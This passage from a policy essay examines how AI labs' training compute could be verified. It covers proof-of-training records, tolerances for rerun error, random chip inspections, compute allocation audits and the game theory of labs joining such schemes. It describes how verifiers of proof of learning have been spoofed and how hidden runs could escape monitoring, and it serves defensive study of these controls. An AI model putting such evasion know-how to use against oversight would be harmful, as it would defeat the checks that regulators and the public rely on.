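Because a teacher can have several students, the standard needs one compute figure to indicate each student's capability and another for all the compute a lab has used. Each student learned from the whole teacher, so its figure should include the teacher's full 5 × 10²⁴. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among ten students would add only 5 × 10²³ to each, and the student in the example would drop back to 6.5 × 10²⁴. The lab's total should include the teacher's compute only once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed tamper-proof processor whose records would prevent double counting, which is appropriate for the lab's total but not for a single student's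 figure.

If the teacher model belongs to another company, the lab may not know how much compute was used to train it. The student's record could then refer to the teacher's own certificate, or give an estimate and label it as one.

### Which runs need a record

Labs run far too many small experiments to document them all in full, so a standard needs a minimum size above which full documentation is required. Labs could stay below that minimum by splitting a run. Three runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each continuing from the weights of the last, produce the same model as a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A simple remedy is to count the compute already used to train the starting model toward each run's total, and to require each run's record to include that model's hash.

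It is often unclear whether a model is new or a modified version of an earlier one, and Erben and colleagues say that frequent updates make this increasingly difficult to tell. Epoch AI's database separates fine-tuning from earlier training partly by how the developers describe it. That is reasonable for researchers collecting public information, but in a compliance report it would let a lab choose its own category. If totals carry over from run to run, how a run is labeled matters much less.

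The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the lab should have to report only the best in each period of, say, six months. This saves work, but the lab could choose the "best" by its own evaluation, and a variant with a lower overall score may be the most capable of writing cyberattacks.

A shared standard would also have to specify when labs register training runs, because a lab that registers a run only after seeing the result can leave out the embarrassing ones. Erben and colleagues propose that labs notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. By then, a lab knows roughly how much compute it plans to use.

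### Commitments, seeds and checkpoints

*OVIG*, the system for checking outsourced training, follows an order that a standard could adopt. Before training, the parties fix the starting model, dataset, settings, random seeds, data order, checkpoint interval and permitted error. After training, the provider commits to the final model and the series of checkpoints. After that commitment, a public random number that the provider could not have predicted determines which segments the verifiers rerun.

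The random choice is important. In Jia and colleagues' original proof of learning, the verifier checked the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a cheat could exploit this kind of shortcut to make the verifier check segments the cheat had chosen.

A standard also has to specify who receives the commitments. If only one auditor holds them, everyone else has to trust that the auditor did not help the lab backdate them. A public log would remove that worry, but rivals could see from its dates when a lab starts a large run. One compromise would be to deposit the commitment hashes with several parties and publish them later.

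For seeds, a standard could use the formula of Choi and colleagues. The lab picks a 32-bit number for the formula from about 4.3 billion possible values, so labs should register each number they use instead of trying many in private. The formula also has to accommodate labs that deliberately change the data mix during training. Choi and colleagues allow for a randomised curriculum, in which the lab declares the mix for each stage and the seed determines the order of the data within that stage.

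Their method needs at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, since otherwise the verifier cannot tell whether the lab used each text in its assigned segment. More checkpoints reduce the computation needed for each rerun but take up more storage. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, and a common optimizer would add two numbers per weight. If each of those numbers takes four bytes, one checkpoint is about 4 terabytes and 100 checkpoints are about 400 terabytes. *OVIG* cut storage almost 2,000-fold in one test by saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step.

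How long labs should keep the checkpoints depends on how long people will rely on the certificate. If a lab deletes them after the first audit, nobody can repeat the audit when researchers find a flaw in the test. It would be safer to keep at least a random selection for as long as the model is in use.

### How much error to tolerate

The standard also has to set how much error to tolerate in reruns. Suppose reruns of an honestly reported segment give errors between 0.01 and 0.03, while reruns of a segment with hidden data give errors between 0.025 and 0.06. A tolerance of 0.02 would fail some honest labs, and 0.04 would pass some false records. Because the ranges overlap, any tolerance would do at least one of these.

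Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet calculate the best tolerance, because researchers lack a precise model of how hardware noise affects training. An earlier attack on proof of learning exploited a loose tolerance of 0.1 over 100 steps, which let a model end up 10% different and still pass. A cheat could invent a series of checkpoints so close together that each step fell within the tolerance. This attack stopped working when Fang and colleagues reduced both the checkpoint interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten. The verifier should therefore set both numbers, but this is not enough by itself, because Fang and colleagues then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

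*OVIG* reran honest training on different types of chip, set a limit based on the largest differences in the first 100 steps, and applied it to the next 3,000. The limit wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of those steps. At that rate, an honest lab that faced 100 independent checks would have a 35% chance of failing at least one.

The developers tripled the limit for the attack tests, and none of the attacks succeeded. But even at this wider setting, a limit set on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments when applied to another. Longer gaps between checkpoints may need an even wider limit, because small differences have more time to grow. These results come from fine-tuning and other training of fairly small models, including one with four billion weights, so the right limit for a frontier run remains unknown.

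The standard must also specify what happens after a failed check. Under *OVIG*'s payment rule, a provider loses its fee and some of its deposit if a single sampled interval fails. That would be harsh on a lab whose public reputation is at stake, and a second rerun on different hardware would be a fairer first response. Alternatively, a standard could require exactly repeatable training, as in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design. This removes the tolerance for numerical differences but slows every run, and an occasional chip error could still make an honest lab fail.

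### Recording reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the lab trains the model on the results. The lab can commit beforehand to the tasks, the scoring program and the starting weights, but not to the attempts, which don't exist yet. It could commit to each batch of attempts just before training on it. Liu and Sharma's records already have a suitable structure, with fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after every update, and of the data used in between.

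Such a record would show which attempts the lab trained on, but not that the model produced them. A lab could include text from an undeclared teacher and label it as the model's own. To catch this, the verifier would also have to rerun some of the attempts, so the lab would have to save the random seeds it used to generate them.

A shared standard would also have to specify which computation counts. If a model writes 16 answers to each question and the lab trains on four of them, generating the answers takes 32 operations per weight for each token of answer length, and training takes 24. A standard that counted only the training would miss 57% of this compute.

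Continual training, where a lab keeps training an existing model on new data, is easier to handle. Choi and colleagues propose that the lab create a new seed for each new dataset. This works only if the dataset is large enough that the lab can't search through the possible orders for a convenient one. Ten documents can be ordered in only about 3.6 million ways, which a computer could search quickly, so labs would need to combine small updates into larger batches.

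### What the certificate contains

"Verified training" could mean very different things. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from proofs of a single property. For example, a single-property proof can show that a lab limited each training example's influence and added a declared amount of noise to protect people's privacy. A training run could pass that test and still exceed a compute limit.

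The claims a certificate can support also depend on what the verifier can see. With access to the training data, Liu and Sharma's system can detect both undeclared data and a false claim that the lab withheld a certain text. With access to only the finished weights, it can detect only the undeclared data. A useful certificate would therefore include the exact claim, the counting rule, the version of each test, the tolerance, the share of the run that the verifier checked and the number of failed checks. It should also name whoever the reader has to trust, whether a chip maker, an auditor or the author of the signing program.

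Labs will want to reveal as little as possible beyond this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the training examples and discloses only hashes, budgets and whether the training met a stated policy. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training generally do not hide the training process, often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it. A standard could require labs to publish that program so that anyone can check a certificate, or let them show it only to an auditor whom everyone else has to trust.

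### Formats that already exist

A standard could build on what software developers already do when they sign files and keep inventories of the parts in their products. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies these practices to AI. It defines six groups of claims about a model's data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and training run. The developer signs the claims with Sigstore, a signing service, and ties them to the hash of the model file, so a customer can check that they belong to the exact file they downloaded.

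| Existing format | What it records | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model signing (Sigstore) | Who signed a file, and that it has not changed since | That the signer trained the model as described |
| Process records (in-toto) | Signed statements about each step of a process | That each step happened as stated |
| AI bill of materials | The datasets, code and other components of a model | That the list is true or complete |
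| Data-provenance fields (*Attesting LLM Pipelines*) | Dataset names, versions, hashes and sampling rules | That the lab used this data and no other |

The hardware claims in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* cover chip type and software versions but not the number of operations, so a compute standard would need to add the operation count. Some fields appear only as hashes. An auditor can use a hashed learning rate to confirm a value the lab reveals later, but outsiders can't use it to compare two labs.

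These formats would save work on file layouts and signatures. That would help because, according to *AIBoMGen*, many AI development environments have no standard way to produce a bill of materials or guarantee its contents. Reruns, proofs or trusted hardware would still have to provide the evidence that the statements are true.

### One standard or several, now or later

A single standard would let auditors build one set of tools and let readers compare labs directly. With several standards, a lab could choose the one it found easiest to pass. But a regulator that can inspect a lab doesn't need the same proof as a rival government, and a flaw in a single test would affect every certificate. The standard should probably specify one record format and one set of counting rules, but approve several tests that verifiers can run on the same record.

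The history of these tests is a reason not to settle on one too early. Some of the researchers who proposed proof of learning helped break it a year later. *OVIG*'s developers later found that an attack that makes small, targeted changes to a model got past both proof of learning and Choi and colleagues' 2023 method in at least one setting each. Choi and colleagues had called their method an opening proposal and said it could not detect small changes to the weights. A government that had written their method into a standard in 2023 would now need to replace it.

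Replacing a test is manageable if the standard has rules for it. Each certificate would carry the test's version number. If researchers broke a test, certificates based on it would lose verified status until the labs passed a new test. The European Commission plans something similar for its guidelines, which it will review in light of experience, enforcement and court rulings, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

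Waiting also has a drawback, because nobody can make a proper transcript of a training run after it ends. If labs start keeping compatible records now, verifiers can later apply better tests to those runs, provided the tests can use what the labs saved. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design needs exactly repeatable training and hashes of intermediate results from every step, so a lab that had kept only checkpoints could not use it for an old run. An early standard could reasonably require the items that are easy to record (hashes of the data, code and settings, the seeds, the itemised compute and regular checkpoints with optimizer state) and leave the more demanding ones optional until someone has shown that the full design works.

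## What does one lab's proof leave unproven?

A lab could keep all of these records, pass every check on a training run, and still have secretly trained a second model. The certificate for the first run would be accurate, but it would not establish completeness, meaning that the lab has disclosed every run it carried out. Shavit concedes that publishing hashed transcripts, as he suggests companies do, would not prove that they "hadn't also" trained undisclosed models.

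A customer who wants to know how a lab trained the model it sells needs only that model's transcript. But a regulator enforcing a compute limit, or a rival that has agreed to slow down, also needs to know about models the lab has not disclosed.

More transcripts can't reveal a hidden run, because the lab will leave out that run's transcript. The chips are harder to hide, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep a single H100 busy for about 115,000 days at full speed. To finish within a year, a lab needs hundreds of chips, and in practice more. Compute is also easy to quantify. The United Nations' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things a verifier can measure. A verifier can therefore start from the lab's chips and ask what each one was doing.

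### Inspecting a sample of chips

In Shavit's 2023 design, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and hash the part of the model's weights in its memory. The moments have to be random because a lab that knew the schedule could swap in other weights beforehand. The lab would have to supply a training transcript that matches each hash. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site, to check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A single hash from an undeclared run could expose that run, because the only true transcript the lab could offer would be the one it was hiding.

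This design requires more records than a standard with a minimum run size would. A fragment of weights doesn't reveal how large the run was, so the lab would need a transcript for every run on an inspected chip, including small experiments. Shavit leaves it to later research to find a less burdensome way of showing that a chip took part only in short runs.

To work out how many chips to inspect, suppose a lab owns C chips, each of which performs a operations a day, and hides a run of H operations lasting T days. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips. An inspector who picks one of the lab's chips at random therefore has a chance of H/(aTC) of picking one from the run. That chip must also have saved a hash. If chips save f hashes a day on average, the chance of at least one in m days is 1 − e^(−fm). Multiplying the two gives the chance that one inspection exposes the run:

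q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fm))

If inspectors examine s chips every m days, they make sT/m inspections during the run, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^(sT/m). For a detection probability of p, this must be no more than 1 − p. Solving for s gives Shavit's formula:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (m / T)

One of Shavit's cases is a lab with 100,000 H100s and a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip saves a hash every ten days on average. Inspectors come every 30 days and want a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Spread over a year, the run needs 314 chips, or 0.3% of the lab's stock. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one hash in 30 days, so q, the share of the lab's chips that hold a hash from the run, is also about 0.3%. Shavit's table gives 771 inspections a year, or about 63 per round.

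The lab would gain almost nothing by changing the length of the run. If it finished in 30 days, it would need about 3,800 chips, and 62 inspections in that one round would give the same 90% chance.

The guarantee strictly covers only runs of twice the limit. The lab might have stopped after the first 10²⁵ operations, so a hash from that part of the run isn't evidence of a violation, and only hashes from the second 10²⁵ count. A verifier that wants to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in total can set H to half that, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

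Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. For the same 100,000 chips, catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 60 inspections a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3's (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) takes about 24,300. Shavit also estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

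These constants date from 2023 and need updating before anyone uses the results. A hidden run is harder to find on faster chips because it needs fewer of them. If the lab's 100,000 chips were three times as fast as H100s, the same run would need 105 chips, and inspectors would have to do about 2,300 inspections a year. The rate of one hash every ten days is also an assumption, because Shavit was proposing the firmware and had no measurements from it.

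### Chips outside the scheme

The calculation assumes that inspectors can pick any chip the lab used. Suppose only a share x of the hidden run's chips are in the scheme, and inspectors still make 771 inspections a year among 100,000 monitored chips. The chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − xq)^771:

| Share of the hidden run on monitored chips | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 68% |
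| 10% | 21% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the last case, extra inspections don't help at all, because none of the chips in the sample worked on the run.

A lab could hide a training run on relatively few chips outside the scheme. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, a year-long run of this size takes about 785 H100s. If the lab had 100,000 monitored chips and 785 unmonitored ones, its coverage (the share of its chips whose work the verifier can account for) would be 99.2%, and it could still hide the run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 7,900 unmonitored chips, reducing coverage to about 93%. A coverage figure is therefore informative only alongside the size of run that the verifier wants to rule out.

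Even an honest lab would find it difficult to have all its chips monitored. Chips that train AI can also run climate models and other non-AI work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these jobs from training. He would also like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research, where compliance would cost too much. Many chips that companies had bought by 2023 lack the security features his design needs. His guarantee therefore applies only to the chips a lab lets the verifier monitor, and he expects verifiers to press labs to add more over time.

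Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, reach a similar conclusion about a different device, a proposed processor attached to each AI chip that would make verifiable claims about the chip's work. They write that compute outside the scheme is irrelevant if the goal is to show that a particular company did nothing dangerous with particular chips. It becomes a problem when the goal is to show that everyone is following a norm, and they think most real policy goals need some assurance of that kind. A lab could truthfully claim that it carried out no undeclared run on 100,000 listed chips, and a careless reader could take this as a claim about the whole company. To support the broader claim, the verifier needs a reliable list of the lab's chips, which depends on chip registers and suppliers. Even then, the claim would not cover the lab's competitors.

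The monitoring devices need checking too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random 1 in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. They also suggest overseeing the factories and allocating devices to customers at random, so that a buyer could not count on receiving the compromised ones.

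### Accounting for a whole data centre

A verifier can also add up the work a lab has declared at a data centre and compare it with what the chips there could have done. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the capacity, the remainder is too small for a large hidden run.

For example, 20,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If the verifier can account for 95% of this, at most 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unexplained, so nobody carried out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips during those 100 days. If it can account for only 80%, 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unexplained, and the verifier can't rule out such a run.

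Over a year, the unexplained 5% adds up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the hidden run. A lab could pause such a run and resume it later, so a series of clean 100-day reports would not rule one out over the whole year.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier could establish both sides of this balance. A neutral cluster would replay samples of the declared jobs, while power meters and other sensors would provide an independent estimate of the data centre's total work.

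A verifier cannot easily tell how much computing a declared job should have taken. If a lab reports a million chip-hours for a job that an efficient team could have done in 850,000, the other 150,000 may have been lost to poor software or used for work the lab did not declare. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. The task is to estimate, from the job and a description of the cluster, the best efficiency the lab could have reached and the power it would have drawn. Until researchers can do this accurately, a verifier might confirm that every declared job took place and still be unable to rule out an undeclared one.

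Expert opinion on how close this is depends on what the verifier wants to check. The United Nations brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check in 2025 or soon after. In his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, considers the technical tools not ready to deploy. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that better tools would allow the centres to reopen. The two views are compatible, because confirming that a data centre is switched off is much easier than establishing what its chips are doing when it is on.

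### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposed that labs start accounting for all their compute without waiting for such tools. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines the disclosures as regular reports of how a company divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like the reports to be public but considers having verified records more important.

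The auditors would check that the lab used its visible compute as it claimed and that it had no hidden compute elsewhere. Lifland argues that almost any rule for pacing (deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI) depends on both checks, because a lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. This includes rules that don't mention compute. For example, if labs agreed to wait some months before using a new model internally, an auditor would still have to confirm that no chip was running it. Lifland has "medium" confidence in these arguments.

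The disclosures would also cover work that a register of large training runs misses. A lab could stop all its large runs and use the chips for thousands of small experiments on better training methods. Lifland warns that when the lab resumed large runs, it could apply all the improvements at once and advance suddenly.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a lab could produce the disclosures. The lab would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and further details that depend on the work:

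| Type of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, which AI agent started the job, and which jobs and agents it started in turn |
| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, and whether the lab uses the results for training |
| Internal use of models | Account, model, number of tokens, whether the results feed into training, and any research jobs launched |
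| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the work that the monitor was checking |

For the last three types, the lab would also keep the text of the exchanges, unless it has promised a user not to retain data. An auditor would have less evidence about exchanges covered by such a promise.

The lab would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and estimate how much compute sat idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Dean and Larsen count work that improves both capabilities and safety as capabilities work. This rule keeps labs from relabelling training as safety work, though a cap would then discourage some safety research. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that many cases are borderline and that a precise definition is hard to find.

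In one illustrative example, a lab spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 2% on customer work that feeds back into training. The rest of its customer work takes 19%, misuse classifiers take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. If the lab chose to slow down, the total for capabilities might fall from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed compute would go to serving customers.

The lab would publish its compute allocation perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classified as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in this category were misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 2% were misclassified, the chance would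 be 45% for one report, but a year of reports would almost certainly include one. A reader would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the lab's own description, which is probably the harder part.

Independent auditing is the final step. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the US government. The auditor's task is to monitor model safety, so it would need a wider mandate to check how a company uses its chips.

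Dean and Larsen consider their basic method "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs a strong incentive to get around it. They worry most that labs will leave work on outside compute out of the log or put capabilities work in the wrong category. Either can happen without an outright lie, as staff look for ways to keep making progress under a cap. Some staff might also hide work from their own leadership. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report include explicit statements that the company is doing neither, published through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. That would give chief executives and boards a reason to investigate before signing.

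Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if labs tried hard to cheat. This figure does not come from a trial. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

If the 6% error is a share of a lab's total compute, it would be small enough for some purposes only. An auditor could easily tell a lab that uses 64% of its compute on capabilities from one that uses 20%. Larsen and Dean also discuss a cap of 15%, under which a lab could reach 21%, two-fifths over the cap, before the auditor could be sure of a violation. The error is far too large for an auditor to rule out a single hidden run. A lab with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and 6% of that is enough for seven runs of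 10²⁵ FLOP each.

A lab could make the accounts more precise by attaching a proof of training to each of the largest jobs in its log. The auditor would then know what happened in those runs and how much of the lab's compute they used. For the smaller jobs, the auditor would still have to rely on the log and its classification.

### Combining independent evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on declared uses of compute and a search for undeclared ones. The search has two parts: accounting for the known data centres, and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A flawless proof of training helps with the declared uses but contributes little to finding a hidden site. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job on its own:

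| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own logs of their activity | Requires trust in suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with repeated samples of declared work | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
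| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Hard for third parties to verify |

The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A lab that had defeated the logging on its chips would still have to explain its power use, and engineers working on a secret run could report it even if the chips were at a site unknown to auditors. If each of three layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. But if all three relied on the same incomplete list of data centres, a run at an unlisted site could escape them all, and the second and third layers would add very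 little.

The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and draws on existing research, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. They expect that determined states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that verification can do harm by exposing trade secrets or concentrating power, and would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

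The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation, and whistleblower programmes require no new technology. A private auditor has no intelligence service, so a voluntary scheme could begin with the other two, whistleblowing and interviews. How well they would work is unclear, because a lab might need only a small, loyal team to carry out a hidden run.

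## Why does the value of verification depend on how many labs take part?

Suppose a lab has accounted for all its chips and proved that it kept to a limit on its training. The proof contains no information about its rivals, whose conduct may decide whether the lab keeps to the limit next year.

The argument for broad participation is that a lab accepts burdensome limits only if it trusts that its rivals accept them too, and that trust requires evidence. A rival outside the scheme provides no such evidence and may gain from everyone else's restraint. None of these premises holds in every case, so the strength of the argument depends on the circumstances.

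### Why rivals matter to a careful lab

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how competition can make a lab less cautious. Responsible development, as they define it, includes testing a system's safety, delaying its release if necessary and abandoning projects that turn out to be too dangerous, all of which take money and time. A company that cuts back on these to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products.

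This pressure is weaker if being first is worth little. A company that enters a market late can build on the leader's research and wait until regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants may often do better than pioneers, and say their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Customers, courts and regulators can also make carelessness expensive. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

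Competitors can come to trust each other through long experience, but a promise to be careful is weak evidence because any lab can make one. In talks on autonomous weapons, some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to agree to strict rules. A proof of training could remove that objection for the labs that provide one. If a lab stays out, its rivals don't know whether it is being careful, and it can release its product first while they spend months on testing.

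### How much trust a lab needs

Askell and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model of two companies, each of which either cooperates or doesn't. Here, cooperating means keeping to a limit on training, and the alternative is racing. A lab that believes its rival will keep to the limit with probability p does better by keeping to it as well if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The lab gets a if both labs keep to the limit, b if only it does, c if it races while its rival holds back, and d if both race. With the invented values a = 5, b = −4, c = 3 and d = 0, the lab should keep to the limit if p is above two-thirds. If c were 4 instead of 3, the lab would need 80% confidence. If c were 6, no level of confidence would be enough, because the lab would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

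Each term in the inequality gives a way to make cooperation more likely. It helps if companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less when they cooperate alone, gain less by exploiting a cooperative rival, and lose more when everyone races.

A proof of training most obviously affects trust. A lab that gave its rival a 50% chance of keeping to the limit might raise that to 90% after seeing good evidence, which is above the example's two-thirds threshold. Regular checks can also reduce the gain from racing, because a lab that breaks the limit must expect its rivals to notice and respond. Askell and colleagues point out that this prospect of retaliation makes cooperation easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly. Frequent verification might therefore make restraint worthwhile even where racing would be the better choice in a single round.

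With several rivals, a lab may need to trust all of them at once. If it gives each of five rivals a 90% chance of keeping to the limit, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. Better proofs could raise each rival's chance to 99% and the combined chance to 95%. But if one of the five stays outside the scheme and the lab can give it only a 50% chance, the combined chance drops to 48%, and even perfect proofs from the other four would raise it only to 50%.

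### A game with six labs

An invented game shows how these incentives work in a larger group. Six labs each decide whether to join a verification scheme that limits training. Joining lowers a lab's payoff by 8, and each other member's verified restraint raises it by 3, so a lab that joins when k others have joined gets 3k − 8. In the simplest version, a lab that stays out gets nothing. In the other two versions, it gets k and 2k respectively, because the members' restraint helps it get ahead.

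| Other labs that have joined (k) | Joining pays | Staying out pays, simplest version | Staying out pays, if outsiders gain k | Staying out pays, if outsiders gain 2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the simplest version, a lab benefits from joining once three other labs are in, so the participation threshold is three. A lab that joined alone would lose 8, and a lab that left a full scheme would give up 7. Having no members and having every lab as a member are therefore both stable, although every lab is better off in the full scheme. With exactly three members, the scheme could grow or shrink, because each member has only two partners and wants to leave, while each outsider would have three and wants to join.

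Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The labs all want the same outcome, but each needs assurance that enough others will take part.

If outsiders gain k from the members' restraint, the threshold rises to five. A lab is clearly better off joining only when all the others have joined, because it then gets 7 instead of 5. A full scheme is still stable, but if one lab left, the other five would do equally well by staying or leaving. If a second left, the remaining four would all prefer to leave.

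A false alarm could start such a collapse. At *OVIG*'s measured false-alarm rate, if six honest labs each faced 100 independent checks, there would be a more than 90% chance that at least one check failed. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop a single mistake from setting off a cycle of distrust. Labs in the scheme could therefore agree to repeat a failed check before anyone withdraws.

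If outsiders gain 2k, a lab that takes the others' decisions as given never has a reason to join. Even when all five others have joined, it gets 10 by staying out and 7 by joining. Yet each lab would get 7 if all six joined and nothing if none did. This is a free-rider problem, whose two-player form is the prisoner's dilemma. A lab that leaves a full scheme gains 3 and reduces the other five labs' combined gain by 15.

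Nobody has measured these payoffs for real labs, so it is unclear which game best describes their situation. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched, or when winning is worth much more than losing, because both increase what a company gains by exploiting another's restraint. They also point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, but the reverse is often untrue. If labs don't know which game they are in, it is safer to design the scheme to deal with free riders.

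### Getting enough labs to join

Labs that stay out only because they fear joining alone can make their commitments conditional. In the simplest version of the game, they could sign a pledge that binds them once four labs have signed. A signatory gets at least 1 if the pledge takes effect and loses nothing if it doesn't. Shavit recommends a similar first step, in which companies publicly commit to the rules they would follow if they were confident that their competitors would do the same.

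A conditional pledge needs a clear condition. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. People could argue about which projects are safety-conscious and how close is close enough. There would be less to argue about if a pledge took effect once four labs had passed the same published tests. The number of labs required also matters, because if all six had to sign, any one of them could block the scheme.

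Labs could also join one after another. Suppose they decide in a fixed order, can't change their minds, and know one another's payoffs. In the simplest version of the game, the sixth lab will join if three others are in. The fifth will join if two are in, because it knows the sixth will follow. By the same reasoning, the fourth will join if one is in, and the third will join even if the first two have refused. The first lab foresees this, so it joins and expects the other five to follow.

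The reasoning fails when labs are unsure about one another. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when firms have incomplete information, but not when they have complete information and identical preferences. They call this "excess inertia" and also examine how far communication between the firms can solve it. In the game with six labs, suppose the first lab expects either all the others to follow or none. It would gain 7 if they follow and lose 8 if they don't, so it should join only if it thinks the chance that they follow is above 53%.

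Going first can be expensive even if the other labs follow. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner show that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the costs when an industry moves gradually to a new standard. The first labs to adopt a proof-of-training standard would probably pay to write the software and find the faults in the tests, and for a while there would be few other labs to compare them with. Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which adoption of a new standard strands users of the old one. This could happen to a lab that had already built its records around another format.

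Moving in small steps reduces the risk of going first. Askell and colleagues suggest that openness works better when companies take turns increasing it gradually, because each then has less to gain by betraying the others at each stage. If the cost of 8 in the game were split into four equal steps, a lab that took the first step would lose 2 if nobody followed. The labs might start by exchanging hashes of their training records, then add itemised compute figures, then allow reruns of selected segments, and only later account for all their chips.

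### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Conditional pledges work less well against free riders. Suppose outsiders gain 2k when k labs take part, and the labs agree to start the scheme only if all six sign. A lab that refused would get nothing, instead of the 10 it would get if the other five went ahead, so all six should sign. But this works only if the other five would give up the scheme when the sixth refuses. They would get 4 each by going ahead and nothing by stopping, so the sixth lab can reasonably expect them to go ahead.

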